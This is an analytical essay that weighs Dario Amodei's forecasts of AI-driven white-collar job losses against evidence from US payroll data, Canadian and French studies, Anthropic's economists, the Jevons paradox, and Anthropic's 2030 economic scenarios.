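On the job site Indeed, American postings for software developers more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell to about a third below their pre-pandemic level by early 2025. Most of that drop came before the end of 2023. AI doing engineers' work can't explain that, because even in March 2024 Anthropic's best model could manage only software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom are better explanations, though some employers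 may have hired less because they expected AI to improve.

The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers' employment held up. A general slump doesn't easily explain that difference, although hiring freezes always hurt newcomers most. The difference fits Axios's account of Amodei's first warning, in which employers stop filling junior positions before they lay anyone off. Still, a fall of nearly 20% among the youngest developers is far from a 90% fall among all developers.

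The first step Amodei listed for Patel is models writing 90% of the code, and the second is models writing all of it. Anthropic has reached the first and is close to the second. Google has not reached the first, and most firms outside the technology industry are probably further behind.

The third step, in which models do 90% of an engineer's tasks from end to end, is harder to judge. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude graded the work. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose what to do next in a research session. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but the models did better only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

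People still choose the direction, and Anthropic's engineers spend more and more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. Amodei had placed that kind of management at the fifth step, but it has arrived before the fourth, when models can do everything engineers do today. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be handling most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months, which means by January 2027 at the latest. A few weeks later, he gave Patel a longer forecast of one or two years. Models arguably do most of this work at Anthropic already. To do all of it, they would also have to choose what to build, where the evidence of their ability is weakest.

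## Employment since the interview, and what Amodei has said since

Software developers are a small part of the workforce, and Amodei's warnings concern junior office staff in general. So far, national employment figures in the US show nothing like the crisis he described. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that in June 2026, four months after Amodei spoke to Patel, unemployment was 4.2% and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Workers in their early twenties have done noticeably worse in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but economists disagree about how much of the difference is due to AI.

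### Fewer openings for 22-year-olds

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended their earlier study to June 2026. They used data from ADP, which handles payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers, and followed a fixed set of those firms with a combined 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up.

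Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they started with, but they had 89. The study's headline figure of 19% is the gap between those two numbers rather than the fall in employment, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the other occupations. Eleven months earlier, the same calculation gave 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

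A gap like this hardly affects total employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Losing 11% of those jobs over three and a half years removes at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, while total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs. Axios had said in 2025 that the losses might begin this way.

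### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect. Their most suggestive result uses Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work alongside it. High interest rates or a weak economy wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The gap also remained when the economists left out technology firms and computer occupations, so the slump in software hiring can't fully explain it.

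Education is the biggest problem for this interpretation. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth, before any adjustments. When the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points, and the margin of error just included zero. In a second sample, of firms they could follow from 2021, the difference shrank from 19 points to 6.

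Employers may have lost interest in new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists were trying to measure. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right.

The economists are also cautious because exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and because the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

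Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause, including Iscenko and Millet (2026), who called the diagnosis flawed. In February the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the three economists work, found no strong evidence that rising interest rates were responsible. After the economists adjusted for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline was not noticeable until 2024, about two years after rates began to rise.

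Remote work is a stronger rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million new-hire records and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries. Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs AI can help with, so either factor seems to explain the fall when considered alone. When Lambert and Schindler separated the two, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI largely disappeared.

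The Stanford economists then added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their data, and the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. One team counted hires and postings and the other counted employees, so both calculations may be correct. I put more weight on AI than Lambert and Schindler do, because remote work doesn't easily explain why the gap kept widening into 2026. But the question is still open.

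The Stanford study is also relevant to Patel's argument that models lack knowledge nobody writes down. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. It grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If AI is the cause, it is replacing beginners who have mainly codified knowledge, while people with the kind of experience Patel wants in a video editor remain in demand.

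### France and Canada

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (June 2026), the French Treasury concluded that studies couldn't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms still made only modest use of AI. It did think that some trends could be linked to AI.

Surveys of firms are inconclusive. Genre and Parpais report that the Banque de France, the country's central bank, surveyed about 7,000 French firms between February and April 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. But in a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) discussed in May, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. That doesn't show that AI creates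 jobs, because a growing firm has more money to spend on new technology.

Canada is the best counterexample to the American findings. In November Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was behind the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The agency's earlier study, published in January, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. CSLS's *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada’s Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026) found the weakness concentrated among teenagers, more than 20% of whom were unemployed by mid-2026, and few teenagers compete for junior jobs in law or finance.

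AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the Canadian slump, but it could still have made things worse in some occupations. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers had a harder time finding jobs in highly exposed occupations, while the rate at which people lost or left jobs stayed about the same in exposed and unexposed ones. It measured this change from 2019, though, so some of it may have happened before ChatGPT was released.

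### What Anthropic's economists found

Anthropic's own measure of exposure scores an occupation by how much of its working time goes to tasks that people already do with Claude. In July Peter McCrory used it to look for unemployment caused by AI and wrote that Anthropic didn't "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among people in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg quotes him as expecting no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI over the following year.

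McCrory's test is good at detecting layoffs but poor at detecting a lack of entry-level jobs. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation, so she can't raise the unemployment rate for accountants even if accounting firms have stopped hiring. So McCrory could be right about unemployment and Brynjolfsson and colleagues could be right about hiring.

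Lichtenberg's headline, which has McCrory explaining why Amodei "was wrong" about a white-collar bloodbath, is premature. Amodei's forecast for entry-level white-collar jobs runs to at least May 2030, and in January he agreed that AI probably wasn't displacing jobs yet. McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027, almost three years earlier. Both forecasts could be right, but most of the losses would then have to come in those three years.

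### The Jevons argument

On 5 May Amodei appeared in New York beside Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Similarly, if AI makes a lawyer's work cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they need as many lawyers as before.

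In Amodei's version, if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them ten times as productive. Whether they keep their jobs depends on how much more their customers buy. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees who prepare 10,000 tax returns a year at $500 each. AI takes over 90% of the work on each return, so the same staff could prepare 100,000. If the AI costs almost nothing and competition forces the firm to pass on the savings, the price falls to $50.

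| Returns customers want at $50 | Employees needed | Firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | $0.5 million |
| 20,000 | 20 | $1 million |
| 50,000 | 50 | $2.5 million |
| 100,000 | 100 | $5 million |
| 200,000 | 200 | $10 million |

All 100 people keep their jobs only if customers buy ten times as many returns, which means spending as much in total as before. More generally, if *e* is the price elasticity of demand (how strongly sales respond to price), cutting the price to a tenth multiplies sales by 10^*e* and jobs by 10^(*e* − 1). Employment stays the same with an elasticity of 1, falls to about a third with 0.5, and roughly triples with 1.5.

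Most people need only one tax return a year, however cheap it is, so the accountants are probably in trouble. Lawyers have better prospects, because many people who could use one can't afford one. The table also relies on assumptions that favor workers. If the AI is expensive, or the firm keeps some of the savings as profit, the price falls by less, but keeping the same number of workers still requires ten times the sales.

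Workers who lose these jobs may find others, since customers who save $450 on a tax return will spend it on something else. Dimon made this argument more broadly when he said capitalist societies are good at "recreating jobs", though he admitted that life isn't always better for a town that loses its factory. Amodei agreed that economies adapt, but added that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that straining the system more than usual might cause a "big disruption". It takes time for new customers to appear and for an accountant to learn another trade.

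### When the last 10% goes too

Amodei expects automation to continue past 90%. In the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called the phase in which people become more productive "the usual hump" and said that the automated share eventually gets close to 100%.

The Jevons argument weakens as automation approaches 100%. A worker who does 10% of each job can handle ten jobs, and one who does 1% can handle 100, so going from 90% to 99% automation requires another tenfold increase in demand to keep employment level. At 100%, more demand creates no jobs of the old kind. McCrory's research suggests that this was still some way off in July, since there was no occupation on the US government's list in which Claude handled every task.

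Amodei's comparison with farming, from the January essay, leaves out demand. When 90% of Americans lived on farms, ten people on farms fed about eleven people, including themselves. If 2% live on farms today, ten feed 500. Each person on a farm now feeds roughly 45 times as many people, but people don't eat 45 times as much. Farming lost most of its workers because demand for food is limited, even though machines still can't run a farm without people.

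So an occupation can lose most of its jobs long before AI can do the last 10% of the work. The pace of change in farming was more reassuring, since the share of Americans on farms took roughly 200 years to fall from 90% to the low single digits. Amodei forecasts that the change for junior office workers will take five years at most.

### Has Amodei changed his mind?

In May, Lichtenberg offered two explanations for Amodei's friendlier tone beside Dimon. New evidence might have changed Amodei's view, or talk of a bloodbath might have become too damaging while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and facing new regulation. In his July article, Lichtenberg wrote that Amodei had moderated in May and "reescalated" in June.

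The dates don't support such a clear swing. Bloomberg published its interview on 17 June, but according to a photo caption in Lichtenberg's July article, it took place on 30 April, five days before the event with Dimon. The interviewer, Emily Chang, reminded Amodei of his forecast for entry-level white-collar jobs and asked whether the figure was still 50% or higher. He answered that he didn't know exactly but was "still the same order of concern". He then gave the argument about the remaining 10%, which he had already made in the January essay and would repeat in New York.

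His view of the danger therefore seems to have changed very little, but he emphasized a different half of the argument. He was speaking beside a bank's chief executive at a financial industry event, and he began with the half in which people become more productive. I think the setting is a better explanation for this than either of Lichtenberg's.

Amodei's explanation is that people cut his warnings down to three seconds. He told Chang that he had always said he didn't know what would happen, and had meant the numbers as "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". That is partly fair, because he had suggested remedies from the beginning. But it makes his earlier statements sound more tentative than they were. He wrote in January that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs, and he should have expected people to quote his percentage and range of years.

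Amodei became more specific about how job losses might happen. He said companies that buy Claude can either save money by hiring fewer people or do more with the same staff, and that Anthropic tries to push them toward the second. He expects AI first to make junior staff in banking and finance more productive and then to do the whole job. He said the economy would be growing quickly, so displaced workers would probably have other places to work, and the problem would be "finding them fast enough". He said he didn't know whether disruption or adjustment would win.

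In June, Amodei and Anthropic focused more on policy. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) considers the possibility that AI becomes a "general substitute for human labor", whose effects many people would find hard to absorb. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that such a future would need new sources of tax revenue and new ways to share it, possibly including public wealth funds. He also wrote that voluntary retraining by employers can't replace a government response.

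These proposals show that Amodei still takes large job losses seriously. He doesn't seem to have replaced his forecast of one to five years with new numbers by early December, and the press was still reporting a version of it in late November.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030, which Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* calls "Scenarios for our Economic Future". Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) present the technical version in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks and ask how many of them AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it helps, and whether it replaces the worker.

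The second of these questions is about diffusion. Anton Korinek told NPR that AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if "nobody uses it" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026). Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it about 10% of the time when it could help. Multiplying the two gives 1.4% of all work.

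| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output compared with no AI | – | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Economic growth that year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
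| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario only requires people to use AI twice as often by January 2030 for the tasks it can affect. In the substantial scenario they use it four times as often, and in the extreme one six times. Because AI can also do more, the share of all work done with it grows by about 35% a year in the modest scenario, 85% in the substantial one and 140% in the extreme one. Even 140% a year is far slower than the tenfold yearly growth in Anthropic's revenue that Amodei described to Patel. Revenue isn't the same as work done, and much of Anthropic's came from programming, but the extreme scenario doesn't require an unprecedented pace of adoption.

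It is also the only scenario in which both unemployment and growth are within the range Amodei has forecast. According to Anthropic, some outside economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed.

In the extreme scenario, workers earn about as much in total as they would have without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Knowledge workers' total earnings are 31% lower, because fewer of them have jobs and those who do are paid less. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the loss. Amodei wants new taxes for this kind of future.

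The model can't be used to test his claim about entry-level jobs, because it doesn't distinguish between junior and senior knowledge workers. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so displaced office workers can always look for physical work. Its unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. If wages in the extreme scenario fell freely, only 2.6% of knowledge workers would be unemployed, but knowledge workers' pay would be 42% lower than without AI. Unemployment could therefore be low even if the outcome were very bad. That doesn't seem to be happening yet, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations had adjusted more through employment than through base pay.

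### Why calm totals fit more than one view

If people do only 1.4% of all work with AI, employment totals should be stable now, whatever happens later. Korinek and colleagues report that in an average month between 2010 and 2019, about 0.8% of employed knowledge workers and 1.8% of other workers became unemployed. So even if AI had replaced a person in all of those tasks, the effect over several years would be hard to distinguish from normal turnover. In many of the tasks, AI only helps the worker and replaces nobody.

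Amodei can say that the models are improving and that large firms are a year or more behind. Patel can say that employers keep their staff because no model can yet learn a whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that firms have hardly begun to reorganize. According to the productivity J-curve, firms will even need extra people while they reorganize. A fourth possibility, based on the Jevons argument, is that AI is already replacing a good deal of work but cheaper services have created enough demand to make up for it.

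Korinek and colleagues similarly conclude that small effects so far could mean either that AI will remain a modest technology or that a much larger change has just begun. All three of their scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. Small effects in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against the extreme scenario, and small effects in 2027 would be only somewhat stronger evidence.

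The level of unemployment is a poor guide too. The rate in June 2026 was 4.2%, already higher than the modest scenario gives for 2030, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. A better sign would be a rise in unemployment among knowledge workers but not among other workers. In the extreme scenario, the rate for knowledge workers goes from about 3% to 18% by January 2030, which no ordinary recession since the Second World War has come close to.
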